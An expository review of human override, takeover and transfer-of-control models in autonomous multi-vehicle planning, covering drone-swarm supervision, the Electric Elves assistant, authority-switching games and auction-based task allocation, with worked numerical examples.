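# Human override and takeover in autonomous multi-vehicle planning

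## What an operator can overrule in a group of autonomous vehicles

In autonomous multi-vehicle planning, software divides a mission among several uncrewed vehicles and revises that division while the mission runs. The vehicles may be aircraft, boats, ground robots or underwater craft, and typical missions are search and rescue, power-line inspection, seabed survey and military reconnaissance. One person, the operator, often supervises the whole group from a control station. The French defence company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, a system in which drones work together under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

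When one operator is responsible for several vehicles, most of them steer themselves most of the time. The operator's authority rests on the ability to override the automation, which means replacing a decision it has made or is about to make. The effect of an override depends on the kind of decision it replaces.

### What the planner decides

A planner decides which vehicle performs each task (task allocation), the order in which each vehicle performs its tasks, and the routes between them. These choices depend on one another. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot turn on the spot, so a task that is close in a straight line may require a long flight if the aircraft is pointing the wrong way. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints*, planned the same 20 tasks for four simulated aircraft twice, once measuring distance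 in straight lines and once along curves that an aircraft can fly. The plans first differed when one aircraft took task 17 instead of task 19, and by the end three of the four aircraft had different task lists. An operator who changes a single assignment can affect the rest of the plan just as widely.

The planner must also replan during flight when new tasks appear, vehicles break down, or radio links drop. In another simulation by Liu and colleagues, one of four aircraft failed 50 seconds into the mission with two tasks outstanding. The program passed both to a second aircraft, which fitted them into its own sequence. *Mission Planning and Execution in Heterogeneous Teams of Aerial Robots* (2023), on drones that support power-line crews, adds that the planner must replan when a lost drone reconnects, because other drones may have taken over its work by then.

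Under central planning, one computer plans for all the vehicles. *RobotFleet* (2025), an open-source framework of this type, has each robot try a task up to three times and then send a request to the central planner, which reallocates the work. Under distributed planning, the vehicles allocate tasks among themselves, commonly by exchanging bids with their neighbours. Central planning needs reliable communication, while distributed planning tolerates poor links but often produces a worse plan, as *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) notes. That paper uses a mixed scheme, in which a central planner first sorts the tasks into clusters and the robots keep some freedom in carrying them out. With central planning, an operator has one place to send an order, but a distributed group may have no single copy of the plan to correct.

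### Five ways to intervene

Suppose four aircraft are searching a flooded valley for stranded people. The software has divided the valley into sectors and assigned several to each aircraft. Aircraft 3 is searching the upper valley when the operator hears by telephone that there are people on a roof in a village downstream. She wants to send aircraft 3 specifically, because it has the best camera and daylight is fading. She can intervene in five ways, each of which takes more control from the automation than the one before.

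The mildest override is to change the goals or priorities. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a search simulator, laid out much like the valley, in which the operator can raise the assumed probability that a sub-area contains a target. The robotics team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gave its operators a tool for drawing a region on a three-dimensional map and changing the reward for tasks inside it. The automation still chooses the vehicle, the order and the route, so raising the village's priority will get an aircraft there sooner, but it may be aircraft 2. CSIRO's paper, *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), calls the region tool powerful but hard to use, which is unsurprising because the operator has to guess what plan a changed weight will produce.

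She can also reject a plan that the software proposes. *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control* (2015) describes a test system, RESCHU, in which the operator picks a low, medium or high tolerance for damage to the vehicles, requests a new plan, and accepts it by clicking a check mark. She cannot write an assignment herself, and rejecting a plan doesn't tell the software what was wrong with it, so the next one may be no better. In the valley, she could keep rejecting plans until one happened to send aircraft 3 to the village.

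The operator can get what she wants by pinning the task, which fixes it to a particular vehicle so that the planner may not reassign it. Barr and colleagues let the operator assign a chosen drone to a sub-area, and CSIRO's regions can apply to one named robot. The automation still flies aircraft 3 to the village and divides its abandoned sectors among the other aircraft. The drawback is that every later replanning has to work around the pin. If aircraft 3 develops a battery fault on the way, the planner cannot reassign the village to aircraft 2 without breaking the pin.

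A takeover goes further because the operator steers aircraft 3 herself. In Barr and colleagues' simulator, operators can do this when a drone seems stuck. The automation still controls the other three aircraft, but it needs information on whether aircraft 3 still counts as available and who is now responsible for its sectors. In CSIRO's system, when the operator sends one robot home, another immediately picks up the released task.

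Operators who have a choice seem to rarely steer by hand. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran controlled half-hour search missions outdoors with CSIRO's robots. When intervention was allowed, operators directed otherwise autonomous robots for 70% of mission time and steered by hand for about two minutes per mission. However, both operators were experts with about 100 runs of experience, and the robots were ground vehicles, which can stand still while the operator looks elsewhere.

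When an operator halts the group, the automation's only remaining job is to keep each vehicle safe. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to circle or land. A halt is the simplest order to formulate, but not the simplest to deliver. *CC-OPI* (2026), which presents an allocation method for drones with poor links, notes that a "pause" signal cannot reach parts of a swarm that have lost contact with the rest. Some vehicles then halt while the others continue with a plan that assumes every vehicle is moving.

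None of the five settles what a vehicle should do when an order conflicts with its sensor data. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) explicitly asks designers whether a drone should treat the operator's input as one more piece of information or obey it regardless of what the drone currently knows about its surroundings. If aircraft 3 is ordered to continue to the village and detects a cable across the approach, it could stop or reroute under the first policy but would have to keep going under the second.

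### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers have used the terms "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes distinguishing them by the person's causal role. A human-in-the-loop system cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution, while a human-on-the-loop system decides by itself, under the supervision of a person who can intervene to change the decision.

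Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, reproduce a ten-level scale of autonomy by the engineer Tom Sheridan. At one level the computer acts once the operator approves, and at the next the operator has a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux consider these adjacent levels different in kind. In the valley example, if the planner proposes to move aircraft 3 while the operator is busy with another screen, the aircraft stays where it is under an approval rule but moves after 20 seconds under a 20-second veto rule.

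One system can contain both arrangements. In Barr and colleagues' simulator, a drone that makes a high-confidence detection stops and waits for the operator. If its confidence is low, it sends an alert that expires, scans further around the object, and dismisses the detection on its own if its confidence does not improve.

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop supervision into three forms. In synchronous supervision, the operator watches in real time and can intervene before a decision takes effect, for example by redirecting aircraft 3 when she sees it on the map. In asynchronous supervision, she reviews what happened and changes what happens next, such as by reading the logs after the morning's flights and adjusting the settings for the afternoon. In anticipatory supervision, she acts before the system runs, perhaps by ruling that no aircraft may leave a sector where it has just detected a person.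 Baum and Laux count such a rule as supervision only if somebody can revise it during the system's life; otherwise it is part of the design. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats advance rules as an addition to live supervision, not a replacement, because the rules also set the conditions for calling a person in, such as a threshold of uncertainty.

A gate, which requires the operator's approval before the vehicles act, is not inherently safer than a switch, which lets her intervene while they act. Baum and Laux argue that a person who approves everything out of habit is in the loop but oversees nothing, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same position. But with a switch, the operator must stay alert to a process that mostly runs without her.

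Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, apply the division to groups of vehicles. They favour central control for missions where failure has serious consequences, partly because they consider it virtually impossible to keep a person in the loop of a decentralised swarm and think synchronous supervision suits such a swarm poorly. Their argument is conceptual, and CSIRO's robots are evidence against its strong version, because operators directed them in real time for most of each mission even though the robots bid among themselves for tasks. The claim is more plausible for large swarms whose behaviour emerges from simple local rules, or for groups beyond the operator's radio range.

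### Three delays

A group of autonomous vehicles relies on its operator for judgement and its planner for speed, and using more of one means losing some of the other. In the missions of Robinson and colleagues, teams with an operator in command found 90 of 96 hidden objects, while teams that explored without direction found 81. Even in the undirected missions, a person checked each detection, and two more finds were not counted because they came after time ran out. Human direction therefore helped, but the margin was modest and there were only two operators.

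The operator needs time to notice and decide. Operators who were directing robots took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds for operators with no directing to do. Neither group was told to hurry, and the robots were slow. But an aircraft flying at 17.5 metres per second, the speed in one of the simulations by Liu and colleagues, covers 1.8 kilometres in 1 minute 43 seconds, in a search area 2.5 kilometres across.

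Larger fleets are harder to supervise because operators have to switch between single drones and the mission as a whole. This adds workload and weakens their grasp of the situation, according to *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface meant to help. One participant in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) had time to read the event details of just one drone. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) estimated how many vehicles one person can control. The predicted number fell by up to 67% once they counted the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator, mainly because operators had lost track of events. Even where operators had to act only on exceptions, it fell by 36%. Team CoSTAR, which competed in an underground search contest, reports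 in *NeBula* (2021) that its single supervisor became a bottleneck even while the radio link was working.

The order then has to reach the vehicle. A radio order may arrive in a fraction of a second, or not at all while a hill stands between the aircraft and the station. Under water, orders are usually hard to deliver. Atyabi and colleagues describe links so slow and limited in bandwidth that vehicles have very little chance to exchange data with an operator during a mission.

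Finally, the group has to agree on a new plan. Computing one can be very quick. The fastest method of Liu and colleagues took about 0.0003 seconds per decision, compared with 3.2 seconds for a slower search, but its routes were on average 9.57% longer. Those times come from one desktop computer and don't include messages between vehicles. According to *CC-OPI*, a common approach in distributed planning is to stop the whole swarm until the vehicles agree, so an operator who wants to move one aircraft in a group of four would stop all four.

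Delays from the operator, the planner and the communication links also interact. The planner may replan while the operator is deciding, and her order to an aircraft then refers to a plan that no longer exists. When the links are good and the central planner is fast, most of the delay comes from the operator, so a better interface is the obvious remedy, but it would help very little if the links were broken.

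### Kinds of evidence

Formal models of passing control to a person calculate when to ask her for a decision and when to stop waiting, given the value of that decision and the harm done by each second of delay. The results are only as accurate as those inputs. Algorithm analysis can prove that a group will reach a plan without conflicts after somebody changes a task. Simulation can measure how long that takes and how much worse the result is, though the simulated radio links are usually more reliable than real ones. Much of the evidence on which vehicle or station issues the plans comes from design studies, which can identify faults that an arrangement permits, such as two vehicles both acting as commander, but not how often they occur.

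Only experiments with operators can show how long people take to decide, how often they are right and whether they approve plans without reading them. Most of these experiments use simulators and small samples. Reports from sea cover vehicles that operators can seldom contact and control mostly through instructions given in advance. These reports rarely include a comparison group. Flight trials test the whole system with real radios and weather, but the company that built the system often reports the results. Accident investigations give the most detailed account of how an override failed or came too late, but each covers a single case.

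## Formal models of when control should pass to a person

When a group of machines asks a person for a decision, the person will usually decide better than the software, but the answer may come late or not at all, and the rest of the group may be unable to continue without it. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) developed a formal model of this trade-off in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, after their own office system had failed.

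### Failures of the first office assistants

The system, Electric Elves, served a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software assistant named Friday that rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a speaker and ordered lunch. Its hardest task was predicting whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user could predict this better than Friday, but constant questions would have been a nuisance.

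In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past answers which decisions to make itself and which to refer to the user. When it referred a decision, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a timeout, so that Friday decided for itself after five minutes of silence, and ran the system around the clock. One user's Friday reached its time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it was correctly applying a learned rule that did not account for the annoyance to everybody else. A third cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.

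Earlier methods used what Scerri and colleagues call a one-shot transfer, in which the machine either makes the decision or hands it over and waits. This may be good enough for one user and one machine, since a late answer delays only those two. In a team, the other members have planned their own work around the decision. If aircraft 3 in the flooded valley asks whether to leave its sector and then waits, the other three cannot tell whether to cover that sector, so one silent operator can hold up all four aircraft. If the software decides without her, it avoids the delay but commits all four to any mistake it makes. The five-minute timeout was too rigid to solve this because it did not account for how much harm a wrong decision would do.

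### Transfer-of-control strategies

A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence planned in advance that sets who may decide, for how long, and what happens if no decision comes. Scerri and colleagues write it as a string of letters. A means the machine decides by itself, and H(5) means the human has up to five minutes to decide. H(5)A is the timeout that failed in the office. D is a change in the group's arrangements that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting or, for aircraft, doing another task first. Under HDHA, the machine asks the human, makes such a change if it gets no answer, keeps waiting, and finally decides for itself. The strategy ends as soon as anyone decides.

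The model compares strategies using four inputs:

- **Decision quality** is the expected value of a decision made by a given person or machine. It weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, so frequent mistakes lower it, and expensive mistakes lower it further.
- **Response probability** describes how likely the person is to reply at each moment after the request.
- **Wait cost** is the loss to the group while the decision is pending. The model assumes that it never falls as time passes and that it stops rising at some deadline. This doesn't fit a swarm that does better if the operator lets it settle before the next command.
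- **Coordination change** is the D action, described by how much time it buys and what it costs.

The expected utility of a strategy is the quality of the eventual decision minus the wait cost and the loss from any D, averaged over the possible reply times. The number of possible strategies grows quickly with their length, so Scerri and colleagues looked for general conditions under which a step is worth including. They found no strategy that is best in every situation.

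### How long to wait

The strategy H(T)A, in which the machine asks, waits for a time T and then decides for itself, is simple enough to work out by hand. Let Q be the quality of the human's decision and q the quality of the machine's, both constant. Let reply times be exponential with rate r, which means that a person who has not yet replied is always equally likely to reply in the next second, and that the mean reply time is 1/r. If W(t) is the wait cost, the strategy is worth

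V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r e^(−rt) [Q − W(t)] dt + e^(−rT) [q − W(T)]

The integral covers the replies that come before the timeout, and the last term covers the case in which none does. Differentiating with respect to T gives

V′(T) = e^(−rT) [r(Q − q) − W′(T)]

If each extra second of waiting harms the group more than the last, the best timeout T satisfies W′(T) = r(Q − q). During one more second of waiting, the chance of a reply is about r, and a reply improves on the machine's own decision by Q − q. Waiting is worthwhile while this expected gain exceeds the harm from the extra second.

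Suppose aircraft 3 detects what may be a person and has to decide whether to break off its search. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the operator's decision is worth 10 and the machine's 6, the operator takes 20 seconds to reply on average, and the penalty for waiting t seconds is 0.002t². The marginal penalty is then 0.004t, and r(Q − q) is 4/20, or 0.2. These are equal at 50 seconds, which is the best timeout. The second row of the table multiplies the waiting penalty by ten.

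| Wait cost | Best timeout | Value with best timeout | Value of waiting indefinitely | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002t² | 50 s | 8.53 | 8.40 | 6 |
| 0.02t² | 5 s | 6.46 | −6 | 6 |

When delay does little harm, the operator answers before the 50-second timeout 92% of the time. Nearly all the benefit comes from asking her, and the timeout adds little over waiting until she answers. When delay does great harm, she answers before the five-second timeout only 22% of the time, so asking is barely worthwhile, and asking without a timeout would be disastrous.

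If every second of waiting costs the same, the marginal cost never rises to meet the expected gain. Scerri and colleagues conclude that a machine that has handed over a decision should then never take it back. In the example, asking and waiting indefinitely is worth 8 if the cost is 0.1 per second. At 0.3 per second it is worth 4, and the machine should not ask at all. The conclusion that the machine should never take a decision back depends on exponential reply times, under which the chance of a reply in the next second stays the same however long the operator has been silent. In practice, a long silence may mean that the operator has left her desk or that the radio link is down. The chance of a reply then falls as time passes, and a timeout can be useful even if every second of waiting costs the same.

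A wrong estimate of the operator can make asking worse than acting at once. Suppose the designer sets the timeout at 50 seconds, but the operator takes 60 seconds to reply on average, which is still faster than the average for the operators who directed CSIRO's robots. The best timeout would then be 17 seconds, worth 6.51. The 50-second timeout is worth only 5.34, which is less than acting at once. Overrating the operator's judgement has a similar effect. If she replies in 20 seconds on average but her decisions are worth 7 instead of 10, the 50-second timeout is worth 5.78, again less than acting at once.

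Some decisions allow a third course, in which the machine acts at once and the operator reverses the action later if she disagrees. This works for an aircraft that turns towards the village, since it can turn back with some loss of flight time, but not for one that drops its only life raft. Scerri and colleagues left reversible actions to future work. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) considers using these strategies for modern software agents and still lists reversibility, along with permissions and the availability of people, among the things the models must accommodate.

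### Buying time

A D action moves the group back to an earlier and usually flatter part of the wait-cost curve. If the group takes the action at time s, buys v seconds and pays a price c, then a decision at a later time t costs it

W(s) + [W(t − v) − W(s − v)] + c

The loss up to time s remains, and later losses build up as if the clock had been set back by v seconds. This version follows the paper's table of formulas because the formula in the running text has two signs reversed.

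In the high-penalty case above, suppose the operator has been silent for five seconds. Aircraft 3 could decide now, which is worth 6, or switch to a nearby task that gives the operator another five seconds to respond. Switching would restore the group's original expected value of 6.46, minus any loss from changing tasks, so it is the better option if that loss is below 0.46. The five seconds already lost don't affect the choice because they count equally against both options.

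The same reasoning applies at the end of the next five seconds. If the penalty for postponing stays below 0.46, the calculation favors another postponement each time until the operator answers, much as Friday did with its 50 delays. Scerri and colleagues avoided this by increasing the penalty for repeated delays, reasoning that a third postponement annoys people more than the first, and by ruling out a fourth. For a group of aircraft, the designer would also have to include a penalty for repeatedly disturbing the other vehicles' plans.

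Gaining time with a D action is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. An operator who is very unlikely to reply probably won't do so in the extra time, and one who is about to reply doesn't need it. Scerri and colleagues also proved that any number of D actions can be optimal for some combination of reply times, decision qualities and wait costs.

### Results from the office

Scerri and colleagues then rebuilt Friday around a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing a sequence of actions when their outcomes are uncertain. This let Friday change strategy when circumstances changed, such as when the user left the office. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and Friday usually handled at least half of those delays by itself. The new version never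 repeated the old one's serious mistakes.

The model's estimates show why one fixed strategy had failed. For a small meeting with the user in her office, asking first and then acting was worth 41.9, compared with 14.8 for acting at once and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with a less important user who was away from the department, asking first was worth 14.6, the same as acting at once. In a separate test with randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. Long strategies were most common when the penalty for waiting rose at a moderate rate. It was usually best to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait when the penalty rose very slowly, and to give that person one brief chance when it rose fast.

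The office calculations used round average reply times for a single research group: five minutes at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. The human error rate was set to zero, so a user who asked for a 15-minute delay was assumed to arrive on time for the postponed meeting. The office experience is good evidence that flexible strategies can avoid gross failures, but it did not test the model's assumptions about people.

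People also changed their behaviour once the assistants were running. Some users preferred to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday classed them as late and delayed the meeting. If vehicle operators also adapt, reply times measured before a system enters service may be wrong afterwards. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, includes social norms and privacy among its lessons, alongside adjustable autonomy.

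Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for changing the group's arrangements and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. The count was highest at intermediate penalties. When the penalty was very low, Friday could decide alone because a mistake did little harm. When it was very high, Friday could also decide alone, because the best choice was clearly to leave the meeting where it was. In between, the best choice was often unclear, so Friday needed the user. A similar peak appeared when they varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but there Friday asked less at the high end because a slow reply was too great a risk.

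This result probably does not carry over to every group of vehicles. In the office, delaying a meeting both gained time and was one of the possible answers to the question, so Friday's own decisions were safer when a delay caused little disruption. In the aircraft example, switching to a nearby task only postpones the question of whether there is a person below, so the decision would stay with the operator for longer when switching causes little disruption.

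The designers also let users place limits on the calculation. A user could forbid Friday from acting on its own in the last five minutes before a meeting, or from moving meetings to lunchtime. The planning method gives these prohibitions priority over expected utility, so Friday must also avoid earlier actions that might lead to a forbidden situation. Ten such rules, collected from all the users, removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations that one version of the planner had to consider. An operator who distrusts the model's estimates can use such rules to supervise the system in advance, because the rules don't depend on those estimates. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* similarly calls for users to be able to constrain modern agents' choices without specifying every action.

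### From one decision to a fleet

Scerri and colleagues compared the office model with an experiment by Michael Goodrich's group on remotely operated robots, which is the model's closest connection to vehicles. The robots performed worse the longer the operator neglected them, but the more autonomous ones were less affected. Scerri and colleagues translated four control schemes, from full remote control to full autonomy, into strategies in the model and obtained curves of a similar shape. The match is only qualitative, and they chose the decision qualities knowing the experiment's results, so it is weak support for using the model to make new predictions.

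A more serious limitation is that the model plans for one decision at a time. Scerri and colleagues point out that if a machine refers many decisions to one person, that person becomes less likely to answer any of them promptly. Machines also need to account for each other. An aircraft that is about to stop waiting may gain nothing by doing so if another will wait anyway.

Scerri and others later extended the approach to 80 simulated air vehicles and two simulated human decision-makers, with the team choosing which decisions to refer. In a hypothetical example, each of the 80 vehicles sends one question every ten minutes, so eight arrive per minute. Two people who need 20 seconds per question can answer only six per minute, so the queue grows throughout the mission. If the team refers half as many questions and they arrive at random, the average time to an answer is about 36 seconds, including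 time in the queue. Using that average in the formula from the earlier example shortens the best timeout from 50 seconds to about 28. The reply rate in the model therefore depends partly on how often the team sends questions, so a designer cannot measure it once with a single vehicle and reuse it for a fleet.

The two people in the 80-vehicle simulation were also simulated, so the researchers had to assume their speed and accuracy. The simulation can test whether the team refers a manageable number of decisions, but not whether real operators would handle them well. Methods that learn when to ask for help also face the problem of competing requests. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) studies how a robot can learn when to request assistance during exploration. It leaves to future work both models of individual users and groups of robots that compete for one operator's attention.

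There is also direct evidence against assuming that the human's answer is correct. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) reports that human advice sometimes made the team perform worse in disaster-response simulations. A person may have a better view of the whole problem than any machine, but it may be impossible to give her a timely and accurate picture of what each machine faces locally. Schurr and colleagues conclude that a team can neither blindly accept nor blindly reject human input. In the model, the operator's decision quality has to depend on the type of decision. It might be high for choosing between the village and the upper valley, and much lower for choosing the path around a cable that only the aircraft's sensors can detect.

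### Takeover as a game between operator and machine

The models described so far concern a single decision. But a takeover lasts for a period, and the operator may later give the vehicle back, so a model has to cover who should be in control at every moment. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats this problem as a cooperative game, in which the human and the machine try to minimise the same total cost. The model divides time into short steps and tracks the vehicle's condition, such as its position, and whether the human or the machine is steering.

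At each step, the human and the machine can each act or stay idle. When the human is steering, control passes to the machine only if both act. When the machine is steering, control always passes to the human if both act. If the human acts alone, she gains control with probability p, the override probability. Each act also has a switching cost, h for the human and a for the machine, which represents factors such as the effort of reorienting her attention or the risk during the change.

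The calculation works backwards from the end of the mission to find the expected future cost with the human in control and with the machine in control. G is how much lower that cost would be with the human in control. While the machine is in control, there are three sensible options.

| Option | Expected net saving |
|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | 0 |
| Human attempts a takeover alone | pG − h |
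| Both sides agree to a handover | G − h − a |

A takeover attempt is better than leaving the machine in control when G exceeds h/p, and an agreed handover is better than an attempt when G exceeds a/(1 − p). An attempt is therefore the best option for some values of G only if p exceeds the critical threshold, h/(h + a). With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If p is 0.7, the machine should keep control while G is below 0.43, the operator should attempt a takeover when G is between 0.43 and 0.67, and the two should agree on a handover above that. If p is 0.4, an attempt by the operator alone is never the best option, and an agreed handover becomes worthwhile once G exceeds 0.5.

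The rule printed in *Flip-Team* differs from this below the threshold because it omits the comparison between an agreed handover and leaving the machine in control. With p = 0.4 and the costs from one of the paper's examples (h = 0.35 and a = 0.2), the printed rule recommends a handover once G exceeds 0.33. The handover costs 0.55, so when G is between 0.33 and 0.55 the rule recommends a handover that produces a net loss.

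The threshold also creates a safety problem when the operator's own attempts to take control are unreliable, because the model then relies on the machine to agree to give it up. This works if the machine can calculate G as well as she can. But an operator often wants to take over because the machine has misjudged the situation, in which case it may not agree. An earlier paper, *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), uses the same transfer rules and extends the game to cases where the two sides' aims partly differ. *Flip-Team* assumes identical aims and lists partly conflicting ones as a limitation.

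Its tests are simulations without human participants. In a one-variable system with a threshold of 0.636, lone takeover attempts first became optimal when p was about 0.68. When p was 0.9, they were optimal in 32 of 40 time steps. In a lane-keeping test, optimal switching reduced a measure of worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with leaving the machine in control throughout. Leaving the human in control throughout reduced it by 17.64%, so switching added only about one percentage point. The test also set p at 0.6, below the threshold of 0.667 that its switching costs imply. A lone takeover attempt was therefore never the best option, so the gain is evidence only for agreed handovers.

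These tests represent the human with a steering formula that corrects errors more strongly than the machine's formula. Its only response delay is the time step of a tenth of a second, and it includes no lapses of attention. The researchers treat p as known. The results show how the best policy depends on such numbers, but they are not evidence that a real operator would match them.

### Estimating the override probability

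*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) applies the same equations to a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, descending to a target altitude. Banik and Hovakimyan set the threshold at 0.6 and chose the values of p, which represents the operator's attention, by hand: 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the main part of the descent and 0.4 near the end. Over 1,000 random starting conditions, the switching policy had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for human control throughout and 45.6 for the machine alone. These results, from the paper's own table, are reductions of 6% and 11%, but its conclusion reports 35% and 47%.

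A simpler policy, which gave control to the human whenever the error exceeded a fixed limit, did worst, at 55.3. This suggests that a large error alone is not a good reason to switch, although the comparison tried only one limit. The paper's description of the optimal policy is also inconsistent, because the simulated human attempts takeovers from the beginning of the flight, when p is 0.3, although the paper's threshold rules out lone attempts at that value. The flight lasts only three seconds, and control switches 1.8 times on average. No person could look at a display, understand the situation and take over at that pace, so the test is better evidence about the mathematics than about supervising an aircraft.

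The paper does propose a way to replace the invented p with data. Over repeated missions, the system would calculate how often the operator intervened when the machine was in control and had not asked for a handover. However, the two 2026 papers define p differently. *Flip-Team* defines it as the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds, which depends on factors such as interface delay, while *Principled Authority Switching* defines it as the likelihood that the operator chooses to intervene. The proposed method measures the likelihood of intervention. To measure the chance of success, a designer would have to record every attempted takeover and calculate the fraction that succeeded.

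The difference affects how a designer should respond to a low estimate. If takeover attempts often fail, the interface or the radio link needs repair. If the operator seldom intervenes, she may be tired or trust the machine too much, and the paper suggests alerting her. But the machine may also be flying well enough that she has no need to intervene. A count of interventions cannot distinguish these cases without a record of when intervention was needed.

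## What happens to a distributed plan when a person changes it

The formal models don't cover what happens after somebody has made a decision. In a group that allocates its own tasks, the decision then has to reach the other vehicles, and they must rearrange their work. Until they do, some of them are carrying out a plan that the operator has already replaced. How long this lasts and how much harm it does depend on how the vehicles reach agreement. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced one of the best-known methods, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA).

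### How the vehicles reach agreement

CBBA alternates between bidding and comparing records. During bidding, each vehicle builds a bundle, a list of the tasks it intends to perform. Its bid on each task not yet in the bundle is the value its route would gain if it inserted the task at the best point. The vehicle ignores any task for which it has recorded a higher bid from another vehicle. From the rest, it adds the task with its highest bid, then recalculates its bids because each addition changes what the other tasks are worth. It stops when the bundle is full or it cannot win any of the remaining tasks.

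The vehicles build their bundles without communicating, so the bundles often overlap (*Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems*, 2026). Each vehicle then sends its neighbours its record of the highest bid on each task, who made it, and how recent the information is. The highest bid wins. A vehicle that loses a task also releases every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would perform the lost task. For example, an aircraft that bid on a second village had planned to fly there from the first. The vehicles repeat the bidding and the exchange with the updated records until the records stop changing.

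*Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* (Buckman, How and Choi, 2019) summarises the method's guarantees. The number of message rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of tasks multiplied by the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two vehicles furthest apart. The final plan is the one a central planner would produce by repeatedly making the most valuable single assignment still available, and it is worth at least half as much as the best possible plan. This holds only if accepting one task never makes another more valuable to the same vehicle. A score that counts fuel can violate this condition, since an aircraft already flying to one village can visit the next with little extra fuel.

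The vehicles also need a connected network, in which a message from any vehicle can reach every other, through relays if necessary. If the network splits, each part can still agree on a plan, but both parts may send a vehicle to the same task. When the network stays connected, agreement can be fast. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) used CBBA in OPS-USERS, a system in which one operator supervises aircraft and boats that search for targets. CBBA produced plans for four simulated vehicles and ten tasks in under one second, though real radio links would add to that time.

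### Pinning a task in a group of three

Suppose three vehicles, V1, V2 and V3, can each perform one task. V1 and V3 can communicate with V2, but not directly with each other. The table gives each vehicle's bid for each task.

| Vehicle | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| V2 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| V3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Without human intervention, V1 takes A, V2 takes B and V3 takes C. No two vehicles compete for the same task, and the plan scores 27, the highest possible.

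The operator now pins A to V2. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes auctions in which a vehicle replaces its own record with a received entry if the received bid is higher. If V2 entered its ordinary bid of 7, V1 would win A back with its bid of 10 at the next exchange of messages. To prevent this, the system has to either give the pin a mark that outranks every bid or withdraw A from the auction. Removing the pin later also takes a message, because the mark stays in the other vehicles' records until something clears it.

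With the pin in force, V2 gives up B. V1 loses A and bids 8 for B, which beats V3's 5, and V3 keeps C. The new plan scores 7 + 8 + 8 = 23 by the planner's measure, so the override lowers the score by 4 points.

But suppose the link between V1 and V2 fails just before the operator sends her order, and V1 never receives news of the pin. V1 and V2 both go to A, and no vehicle serves B. A second visit to A adds nothing, so the score is at most 10 + 8 = 18. The override accounts for 4 of the lost points and the missing message for at least 5. A better radio would recover only the points lost to the missing message. If V3 missed the news instead, the group would lose no points from the missed message, because V3 performs C under both plans. The loss depends on whether the news reaches the vehicles whose tasks change, so an interface could show the operator that a pin is pending until those vehicles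 confirm it.

The score also leaves out anything the operator knows that the planner does not. If V2 has a better camera than the planner assumes, its visit to A might be worth 12. The pinned plan is then worth 28, and she was right to override. With the other values unchanged, the pin improves the plan whenever V2's visit to A is worth more than 11. But if V1 does not learn of the pin, even a visit worth 12 leaves the group with 12 for A and 8 for C, a total of 20, which is less than the 27 it would have had without her order.

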